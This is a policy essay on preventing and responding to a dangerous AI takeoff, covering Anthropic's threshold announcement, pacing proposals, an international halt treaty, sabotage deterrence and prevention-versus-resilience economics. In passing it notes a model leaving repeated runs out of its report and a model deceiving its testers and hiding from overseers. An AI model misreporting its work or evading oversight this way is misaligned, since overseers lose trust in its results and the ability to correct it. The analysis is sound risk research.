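| 2 November | This has already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
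| 9 November | Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain. |
| 10 November | The company has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. |

The last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Relying on expectations is also sensible, because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when people built the model, and a company that waited for them would always act late.

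### What followed, and who could check

The policy did not require Anthropic to stop anything when the company met the threshold. Anthropic had planned ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development that other AI systems would search for problems, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It also planned to become better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed that last goal on 6 October, five weeks before the announcement. On the rest, it told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

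Anthropic promised to delay development in only two circumstances. The first was if it had a clear lead over its competitors but no strong argument that it had contained the risk. The second was if its competitors had all shown strong safety measures and its own fell short. It also said it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

Twenty days after the announcement, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents these actions as voluntary first steps towards laws he wants for the whole industry, not as carrying out an if-then commitment. Meeting the threshold may have influenced the decision, but a competitor or regulator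 could not have relied on that beforehand.

Outsiders could check some of this from public documents. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used them to conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, four days before the company announced it. She works at METR but had not taken part in its assessment or seen the unredacted report. METR had far better access, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what it learned about the August statement. In the private version of the report, Anthropic had written that it was plausible the acceleration exceeded a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

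The forecasts are harder to check. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected, but it did not let METR publish forecasts for future models, among other things. Zinner notes that Anthropic has not said which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had earlier reviewed a different section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review, though it made no redactions.

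Anthropic's policy commits the company to a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this same threshold. If only future models will cross it, the commitment may not yet apply, even though the company has announced that it has met the threshold.

Anthropic made the announcement in documents for its planned share sale, and Zinner found no separate one on the company's news or policy pages. A company that misleads investors can face lawsuits, so securities law may have contributed as much as the safety policy to the disclosure. This benefit is accidental, and a company with no plans to sell shares would not face the same pressure.

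The commitment worked fairly well as a warning because it gave the company a reason to measure acceleration and gave outsiders a definition to hold it to. But it was a weak contingency plan, since the company chose most of its response after the commitment was triggered. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments need to verify and enforce such commitments and have their own measures ready. Developers' thresholds currently differ, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a company has crossed one.

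### American, British and Chinese plans

The United States has been building emergency capabilities from scenarios the longest, but its national list of capabilities dates from 2007 and rests on the terrorism-heavy scenarios described above. Players in the RAND exercise thought the country lacked both the plan and the tools to find and shut down compromised systems. Later measures have dealt mainly with detection. EM360Tech (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June directed agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework. California has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. Such reports help only if the officials who receive them have the authority and means to act.

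Britain has a better system for testing its readiness. In 2026 the government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a *red team* look for weaknesses by playing the adversary. AI fits poorly into this system. The risk register lists it as a chronic problem rather than a possible sudden emergency. The risk assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and any that officials think are less likely than once in 100,000 years. Officials have written scenarios for AI in 2030 but have not turned them into a list of things the government must be able to do. Mengesha and colleagues could not find a body responsible for this.

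China revised its national emergency plan in February 2025 and included AI among the risks it covers. It is harder to tell from outside whether Chinese agencies have turned this into specific duties and drills, so any ranking of the three countries would be mostly guesswork.

A government can cut off computing power more easily inside its own country than abroad, so a British plan would depend more on foreign companies and allied governments than an American one would. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that any government start with two steps that require few resources, naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking that institution's working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators. They cite research by Chatham House, a British policy institute, which found that governments built such networks during the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack and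 COVID-19, although having them beforehand would have been more useful.

The United States and China have started on one item that every group in the RAND exercise wanted. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and planned further talks for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

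A channel between Washington and Beijing would matter most in the first week of a crisis like Robot Insurgency, when Washington might suspect Beijing of the attack. American officials would then have to decide whether to believe a Chinese denial, a problem that the nuclear hotline shares. Technical evidence, such as copies of the attacking software, would be more convincing than assurances, but the two governments would need to agree beforehand on what they would share and how to define an incident. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as calling such events "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government calls them "AI incidents". Both terms refer to AI in general, but an officer reading the American one during a crisis could easily take it to mean something far more alarming.

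## What would preventing a dangerous AI takeoff take, and what does it cost?

A dangerous takeoff needs several things to happen in a row. A developer trains a more capable model, puts it to work on AI research and uses the results to train a better one. At some point a model turns out to have goals its developer never intended, or somebody steals it, or its owner uses it to dominate everyone else. Each preventive proposal is meant to stop one of these steps.

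| Route | The link it would break | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and security work before training | Models acquire bad goals, or thieves copy them | The developer |
| Limits on using AI for AI research | Each new model speeds up work on the next | Developers, probably under a law |
| One company's delay | That company trains its next model | The company |
| International halt | Anyone trains a much more capable model | The United States, China and eventually almost everyone |
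| Threatened sabotage | A government races for dominance | Rival governments |

*Alignment* means making a model's goals match what its developers intend, and security mostly means protecting its weights from theft. Only this work could make a fast takeoff safe. The other routes gain time, which someone still has to use well.

### Proof of safety first

The simplest rule would require a developer to show that a model is safe before using it. The developer writes a *safety case*, an argument that the model will not cause serious harm or escape control, and outside auditors can stop the work until the argument convinces them. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks this would slow development too late, when the danger is already close and developers might be less able to slow down than expected. A rule about deployment also does not protect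 research secrets, which a spy could steal from a company that had never deployed anything dangerous.

Westover's other, more damaging complaint is that nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm won't do any. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let the work continue, and might approve dangerous models.

Amodei still wants governments to be able to block a dangerous model, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects disputed judgement calls under any process, but would rather have the government make them than the companies. Lifland is probably right, though this is only weak support for giving governments that power.

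### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed *pretraining* its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than the company could then provide. No incident prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

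Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As a third measure, the company waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

The AI Futures Project ran the training delay through its forecasting model. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived two to three days later, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

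A six-week delay shrinks to a few days because research carries on. In the model, which the AI Futures Project described in December 2025, an AI system's ability depends on two quantities multiplied together:

*effective computing power = computing power used in training × efficiency of the software*

Efficiency grows with research effort, which depends on how many experiments a company can run and on its "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The project runs this simulation many times with different assumptions and reports the middle result.

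Postponing a training run stops none of that research. During a six-week delay, the staff and their existing AI systems keep improving the methods, so the run starts with better ones. If methods were improving threefold a year, a run that began six weeks late would need about 12% less computing power to produce the same model. The loss is six weeks of research help from the new model, much of which the current model can already supply.

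The exact figure deserves little trust because only some of the model's inputs come from data and the rest are guesses. METR found that the model's conclusions hold up when it is greatly simplified, but that nobody is sure how to measure progress in algorithms or how computing power translates into automated work. The model had also given very low odds to the acceleration METR later found at Anthropic. Still, a delay that leaves research running can't postpone much, whatever the exact numbers are.

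Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, a competitor might reach the same capabilities on the original schedule.

### What a delay can do besides postpone

Anthropic said its purpose was to improve and protect the next model, and a count of days does not measure either. If the company fixes a security weakness during those weeks, thieves cannot use it to steal the new model. If it finds a better way to train honesty, the new model benefits from the start. Neither benefit is certain, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether the time made a difference.

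An economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, suggests how large such benefits could be. In the model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. Moving some computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. New capabilities still arrive on the same dates. The best rule that also slowed capability research reduced the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

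These results assume a rate at which safety research reduces danger, and nobody has measured that rate. But they show that a measure can be worth taking even if it causes no delay, so the transfer of 100 employees may matter more than the six weeks.

A delay might also persuade competitors to follow. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race. He adds that a company can set a good example while in second place.

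Karpf (2026) argues more bluntly in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry cannot restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's worries have not led him to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei has compared outside monitors such as METR to bank regulators, but Karpf replies that banks listen to regulators because the government can punish them. The training delay, which came after Karpf wrote this, is some evidence against his view, although Anthropic could still legally start the run tomorrow.

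### Slowing the research itself

A waiting period works on the link between one model and the next. The company may train a new model and sell it, but for some weeks its researchers have to make do with an older one. If the help AI gives to research doubles every *d* days, a wait of *w* days reduces that help to

*2^(−w/d) of what it would have been*

| Time for AI's help to double | Help lost with a 14-day wait | Help lost with a 60-day wait |
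|---|---|---|
| Four months | 8% | 29% |
| One month | 28% | 75% |

The wait therefore slows progress more when progress is faster, which is useful. Amodei describes it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". He proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the computing power that goes into capability research. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In the paper's example, a company that spends 64% of its computing power on capability research cuts this to 19% and gives most of the freed computing power to customers.

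The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of all these measures.

| Measure | Median or rough delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |
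| 15% cap on computing power for capability research from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found similar delays for superintelligence, of 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. Gould and Bostock used the same model, so this checks the arithmetic more than the assumptions. They also point out that these delays are much shorter than Amodei himself hoped for. His first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

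A cap on AI R&D compute slows research immediately, while a deployment lag matters more later. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favours the cap but treats using both as ideal. It is hard to decide which computing jobs should count towards a cap. An experiment on why a model lies may also show how to make it more capable, and a company under a cap has a strong incentive to classify that experiment as safety research.

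OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested shared limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models with perplexity below a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models better. Such a limit is easier to check than a safety case. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could get around the limit, for instance by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining.

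### An international halt

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause in AI research and then a hard push for an international deal.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligent AI, set out a draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States alone stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that nearly every other country joins, with sanctions for some of those that refuse.

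The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum. But people could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

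Verification relies on tracking the chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and follow new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster of that size, with each chip doing roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could break the rules by passing the lower limit in two weeks, but it would need about four years to reach the upper one.

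Inspectors would start with physical access to the chips, to check whether a facility was running old models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this checking.

The treaty would also ban some research, though its designers admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. A single breakthrough could make this happen sooner. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments would monitor it through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

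If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its project by other means. The halt would end when alignment research had a record of success over many years and experts agreed that its methods worked, which could take decades.

Most of this is technically plausible, and the chip limits look much easier to check than a promise to be careful. But the designers wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research. They wrote that controlling models already capable of that would require more invasive measures, including policing how people run them as well as how they train them. AI already does a quarter of Anthropic's research work under broad supervision, so the treaty may come too late to avoid those measures. And because the chips would still exist, a country that left the treaty could resume development quickly.

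The political problem is bigger. Scher and colleagues say the will for such a treaty does not exist, so they suggest building up to it, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is a small step of that kind.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested a route that needs much less trust. They call it *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival close to building overwhelmingly powerful AI would have a reason to sabotage the project, because it would fear defeat if the rival kept control of the system and disaster if the rival lost control. It could spy on the developers, quietly corrupt a training run, attack the power supply or, ultimately,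 bomb the data centre. If every government expects such sabotage, none gains by racing to build the system first.

The threat of a strike is meant to prevent a takeoff, but carrying it out is a reaction, and like any reaction it has to happen within a limited time and may be set off by a false alarm. A nuclear explosion is an unmistakable reason to retaliate, but a government deciding whether to strike an AI project would have to guess what is happening inside somebody else's computers. If it waits until it is sure, it may strike too late, and if it strikes on suspicion, it may start a war over a project that was years from success.

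The threat of sabotage could cause the crisis it is meant to prevent. A country that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work, bury its data centres and move faster, and its rivals have a reason to strike before it finishes. When tensions are high, the country could mistake an ordinary power failure for an attack. There may also be no suitable target, since a better algorithm can be stored on a laptop.

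Hendrycks and his co-authors reply, in effect, that governments will consider sabotage anyway, so they should make the situation stable. They recommend spelling out the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres far from cities. These measures would help with accidents and misunderstandings, but a president still wouldn't know how close a rival was. The MIRI treaty also relies on disruption as a last resort, but governments would first have better evidence from inspections and would already have agreed on what counted as a violation.

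### Riding it out

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes that the United States prepare to survive another country reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, rather than try to win the race or slow it. AGI is AI that roughly matches people across the board. Frelinger and Mueller worry that a government will take reckless risks if it expects the first country with AGI to dominate the rest. To prepare, the United States would make its AI industry harder to knock out and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

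The idea comes from the Cold War. Just as hidden submarines make a hasty launch less necessary, a country confident that it could withstand a rival's AI would have less reason to sabotage it or cut corners to keep up. The strategy needs no treaty and gives up none of AI's benefits.

Rideout deals with wars between countries much better than with a system nobody controls. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can generally keep up with attack. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI may be able to attack the power grid before anyone has finished protecting it. Rideout makes sense alongside a slowdown, but it would be a poor substitute for one if alignment turned out to be hard.

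### Which problems can wait for better AI?

Time before a takeoff is short, so people need to know which problems they can leave for later. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who compared an intelligence explosion to a century of events squeezed into a decade, argue that some can wait because far more capable AI will be better at solving them. Waiting works only if that AI can help before the problem arrives and while the good options are still open.

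A defence against a weapon that only advanced AI could invent might meet both conditions. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power does not meet them, because whoever seized power would control the AI that was supposed to help. New laws and institutions also need an early start, since they take years to set up. Some agreements are easier to reach before anyone knows who will benefit most. Countries may agree to share the resources of space, for instance, while none knows who will be able to reach them, but the likely winner will be much less generous once everyone knows.

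Alignment is the problem developers would most like to hand over to AI, and several hope to automate much of the research. Scher and colleagues call this a gamble. The first systems able to help may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and better ones would be more dangerous. People would also have to trust the systems' work before knowing whether they were trustworthy. When Epoch AI gave models a research project, one model left its repeated runs out of its report. A similar omission in a safety study could be disastrous. AI can do some of the work, but people need to be able to check the results themselves.

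### The price

Slower progress means later benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years afterwards. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a year's delay held back treatments that would have saved a tenth of them. Measured against the eight billion people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than

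*6 million / 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points*

That threshold is low for anyone who thinks the chance is around 10%, as many experts do. Counting future generations would lower it further. But a delay has to reduce the risk to meet any threshold, and a year's delay in which nobody did useful safety work would lose the same six million lives.

The drawback that governments mention most is losing ground to rivals. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and he rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the lead in computing power matters more than the lead in models. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. By his estimate, a leading American company has about 3.5 times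 as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The American company could therefore slow down for a while and still catch up.

According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a US slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Haste can also cause delays. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

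His argument depends on keeping advanced chips out of China, and on American companies not being so divided that the Chinese government could overtake each of them by pooling its chips. The argument supports a slowdown of months much better than one of decades.

Finally, prevention would concentrate power. Some authority would have to decide who may train a model, and it would also have to inspect chips and track researchers. A government could use these powers against its critics or its favourite company's competitors. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligent system. They suggest giving several countries a say, defining the inspectors' powers narrowly and making the inspectors' work public. These safeguards would have to last for decades, in countries whose leaders might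 have good reasons to want them removed.

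## How should effort be divided between prevention, planning and reaction?

No method of preventing a mistaken launch or a dangerous takeoff is certain to work, so it makes sense to prepare for failure too. But preparation takes money and attention away from prevention, and some preparations create risks of their own. The best division depends on what another dollar spent on each would achieve, and on how much anyone knows about the danger.

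### Three layers, multiplied

To cause human extinction, a disaster has to get past prevention, response and resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the chance of this as

*p = c × g × e*

Here *c* is the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins. *g* is the chance that the response to a catastrophe, once begun, fails and it becomes global. *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or leaves the survivors unable to recover. Contingency planning mostly works by lowering *g* and is not a separate layer.

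If *c* is 0.1, a catastrophe begins in 100 of 1,000 possible versions of the coming century. If *g* is 0.9, it becomes global in 90 of those 100, and if *e* is 0.2, humanity dies out in 18 of those 90. The extinction risk is therefore 18 in 1,000, or 0.018.

| Change | Calculation | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.018 |
| Halve *c* | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.009 |
| Halve *e* | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.009 |
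| Cut *g* by 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.016 |

Halving *c* lowers it by only 0.05, but reduces the extinction risk 4.5 times as much as lowering *g* by 0.1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times each factor can be halved for a given amount of money, since halving any factor halves the extinction risk.

A factor close to 1 is usually hard to halve. For a large asteroid strike, *g* is almost 1, so under the rule more effort should go to deflection and food supplies than to response.

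Under the rule, halving *c* and halving *e* are equally good because only extinction counts. In the example, halving *c* also prevents 50 of the 100 catastrophes, while halving *e* prevents none. Anyone who cares about disasters that humanity would survive therefore has a reason to prefer prevention when both halvings take the same effort.

### Why a large budget should be spread

The first improvements to a layer are usually the cheapest. Suppose the first halving of any factor costs $1 billion, the second $2 billion and the third $4 billion. A government with $7 billion could halve *c* three times, cutting the extinction risk to 1/8 of its original level. It could instead halve *c* twice, *e* twice and *g* once for the same money, cutting the risk to 1/32.

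With only $1 billion, the government could afford just one halving, so it could not divide the money between layers. If the first halving of *g* cost $10 billion, the government should spend nothing on *g* and halve *c* and *e* twice each, which would cut the risk to a sixteenth for $6 billion. The advice to fund all three layers therefore holds only if the budget is fairly large and each layer has a decent chance of stopping the disaster.

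### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the three chances gives the right answer only if *g* and *e* are estimated for cases in which the earlier layers have already failed. Someone who estimates each layer separately can easily forget that the same cause might weaken all of them.

Suppose governments are equally likely to cooperate well or badly over the coming decades. If they cooperate well, each of the three layers fails 10% of the time, and if they cooperate badly, each fails 50% of the time. The extinction risk is then 6.3%, the average of 0.1% under good cooperation and 12.5% under bad cooperation. Cubing the average failure rate of 30% would understate the risk at 2.7%.

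Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such causes underlying risk factors, and give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, when two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack had closed another airport, and the diverted planes were blocking the taxiways, so pilots had to taxi along the runway that others were using for take-off.

In both nuclear launch and AI takeoff, a single cause can weaken prevention and reaction together. A political crisis could make false alarms more frequent, leaders more willing to believe them, and countries less willing to help each other after a launch. An AI model that deceives its testers has already got past one part of prevention, and the same skill would help it hide from the people who are supposed to raise the alarm.

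Some measures strengthen several layers at once. If better relations between governments cut *c*, *g* and *e* by 20% each, the extinction risk would fall by almost half. Protecting a model's weights from theft is another example, because it prevents misuse and leaves fewer copies to find in an emergency.

Other measures help one layer and harm another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic slow the disease but may slow research on a treatment. Wildavsky and Nichols warn in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that a reactor's safety systems can interfere with one another. Keeping missiles ready to launch on warning is a response measure that raises *c* because of false alarms. If such a measure makes catastrophes 10% more likely to begin, it has to lower *g* by about 9% to break even.

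### Avoiding a loss or making it smaller

Economists have a similar model for deciding how much to spend. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguish *self-protection*, which makes a loss less likely, from *self-insurance*, which makes it smaller. In the simplest case, the person paying is *risk-neutral*, meaning that they care only about the average result, and wants to minimise

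*expected total cost = x + y + P(x) × L(y)*

where *x* is the spending on prevention, *y* is the spending on reducing the loss, *P* is the probability of the loss and *L* is its size. If an extra dollar of *y* makes the loss *k* dollars smaller, it saves *P × k* dollars on average. Better prevention lowers *P*, so it also lowers the value of reducing the loss.

Suppose a house has a 2% chance of burning down each year, and a fire would cost $500,000. Sprinklers that cut the loss by $200,000 would save an average of $4,000 a year. If rewiring the house halves the chance of a fire, the same sprinklers would save only $2,000 a year. Sprinklers that cost $3,000 a year are therefore worth buying only if the house has not been rewired. Installing sprinklers first would likewise reduce the value of rewiring from $5,000 to $3,000 a year.

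This is consistent with the advice to spread a large budget, because the two models cover different decisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues model how to divide money that someone has already decided to spend on a risk. Ehrlich and Becker's model also shows when to stop spending. Each further halving removes half of the remaining expected loss, so it prevents less loss than the one before.

Preparing to limit the damage from a catastrophe can be worth a great deal even after prevention has made it less likely. If a nuclear war would cost $100 trillion and had a 1% chance of happening each year, a measure that cut the damage by a tenth would be worth $100 billion a year. If prevention halved the chance of war, the same measure would be worth $50 billion a year, which is still enough to buy a lot of stored food.

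Risk aversion complicates the model because a more cautious person may not spend more on prevention. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) treats this relationship as a puzzle. An owner who pays for rewiring and still loses the house ends up slightly worse off than one who loses it without paying. Sprinklers improve that worst outcome, so a cautious owner might prefer them.

Wasting money on prevention that fails matters little if nobody would survive. It matters more for a nuclear war with many survivors, who would have less to eat if their government had spent everything on prevention. Insurance payments cannot make up for such a loss. *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, by Cook and Graham, extends the analysis to things that money cannot replace.

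### Wildavsky's case for learning from error

These models assume that people know which disaster they are guarding against. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that they usually don't. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) compares *anticipation*, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with *resilience*. In a passage quoted in Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, he defined resilience as "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". This is broader than Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' use of the word, because it includes reacting and learning as well as recovering.

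Wildavsky's first argument was that most important dangers come as surprises. In *Aaron Wildavsky*, an interview by Phillips, he said he had asked many people and searched the literature for anything important that someone had predicted in his lifetime, and had found nothing. His example of an unforeseen danger was AIDS. Nobody could have prepared a remedy for it, but a flourishing biotechnology industry greatly helped the search for one.

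He also argued that preventing imaginary dangers uses up the resources people need for real ones. Suppose experts suspect 100 dangers, each costing $1 billion to prevent, and only two are real. Preventing them all costs $50 billion for each real danger, and that money is no longer available if the next disaster is one that nobody listed.

Money spent on growth, by contrast, can help against almost any danger. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income would reduce the risks to a 45-year-old man working in manufacturing about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Unlike a flood wall, which is useful only in a flood, wealth, knowledge and good communications are useful in emergencies that nobody expected.

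Wildavsky's last argument was that people learn from small errors. He defended this view in *Trial Without Error* (1979), four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He wrote that the steam engine would never have survived if inventors had needed a guarantee against harm before trying anything. A society that relied on prevention might have fewer disasters, but he expected them to be worse, because it would have given up the resources needed to recover. Its large organisations would also all respond in the same way, and that response was likely to be wrong and late.

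Wildavsky supported prevention when people know what will happen, how and when, and have a remedy that does no more harm than the event itself. Short (1990) explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that both the prediction and the knowledge of what to do have to be good. When only one is good, Wildavsky preferred to rely more on resilience.

Short accepts much of this but thinks Wildavsky gives trial and error too much credit. Health also improved because governments monitored it and looked for hazards, which is a form of anticipation. Short adds that the people harmed by an error are often not those who gain from the trial, so a good average result may still be unfair.

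### Errors that nobody can correct

The strongest objection to Wildavsky is close to Bostrom's point that nobody can learn from an existential disaster afterwards. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, give four reasons why trial and error works badly for some technologies:

- An error can affect the whole world.
- The damage may be irreversible.
- Evidence of the error may take years to appear. It took about 25 years to build a persuasive case against the insecticide DDT.
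- There may be too many possible hazards to monitor.

Wildavsky partly agreed. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), Wildavsky and Weiner wrote that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky was willing to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they arose.

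But he also had a good reply: "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." Theory can produce endless possible disasters, and some of them are not real dangers. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere, for example, were relying on a theory that was wrong. An event that would end civilisation has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its chances. This makes prediction least reliable for the events that seem most necessary to prevent.

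Wildavsky's argument is strong against trying to prevent every conceivable catastrophe, but much weaker against preventing a mistaken nuclear launch. Past false alarms show how such errors arise and that a few more minutes of checking can usually expose them. Nobody can predict when the next one will happen, which Wildavsky would also have wanted to know, but a permanent change such as taking missiles off alert doesn't require a date.

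Bad predictions also weaken reaction. A circuit breaker needs a trigger set in advance, and a contingency plan needs some idea of what might go wrong. Britain, for example, had planned for an influenza pandemic when COVID-19 arrived. General resources such as wealth and biotechnology avoid this problem, but they take time to turn into something useful. Biotechnology eventually helped to control AIDS, but effective combination treatment arrived only in the mid-1990s, about 15 years after doctors identified the disease. Even a very wealthy society could not develop a new defence in half an hour, and probably not in three weeks.

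Wildavsky's reply is harder to dismiss for AI takeoff, because people know the likely cause only in outline and disagree about the remedies. The closest case he discussed was the release of genetically engineered organisms, which he supported because even its critics thought serious harm very unlikely, while the benefits were large and near-term. AI also offers large benefits, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at around 10% can accept Wildavsky's way of weighing risks against benefits and still decide to slow down.

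### Starting strict and relaxing later

Morone and Woodhouse looked for a practical compromise by asking why risky civilian technologies had not caused a catastrophe in the United States. They thought luck might be part of the answer, but they also found the elements of a sensible method. Regulators first assume the danger is serious and protect against the worst outcome. They then test the most important risks and monitor the technology in use. Finally, they tighten or loosen the rules based on what they learn.

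The best example is recombinant DNA research, which splices genetic material from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and start an epidemic, so laboratories worked under strict containment rules. Researchers then simulated the worst cases in the laboratory, focusing on the bacterium used in most experiments. The results were reassuring, and thousands of experiments caused no known illness, so regulators gradually relaxed the rules.

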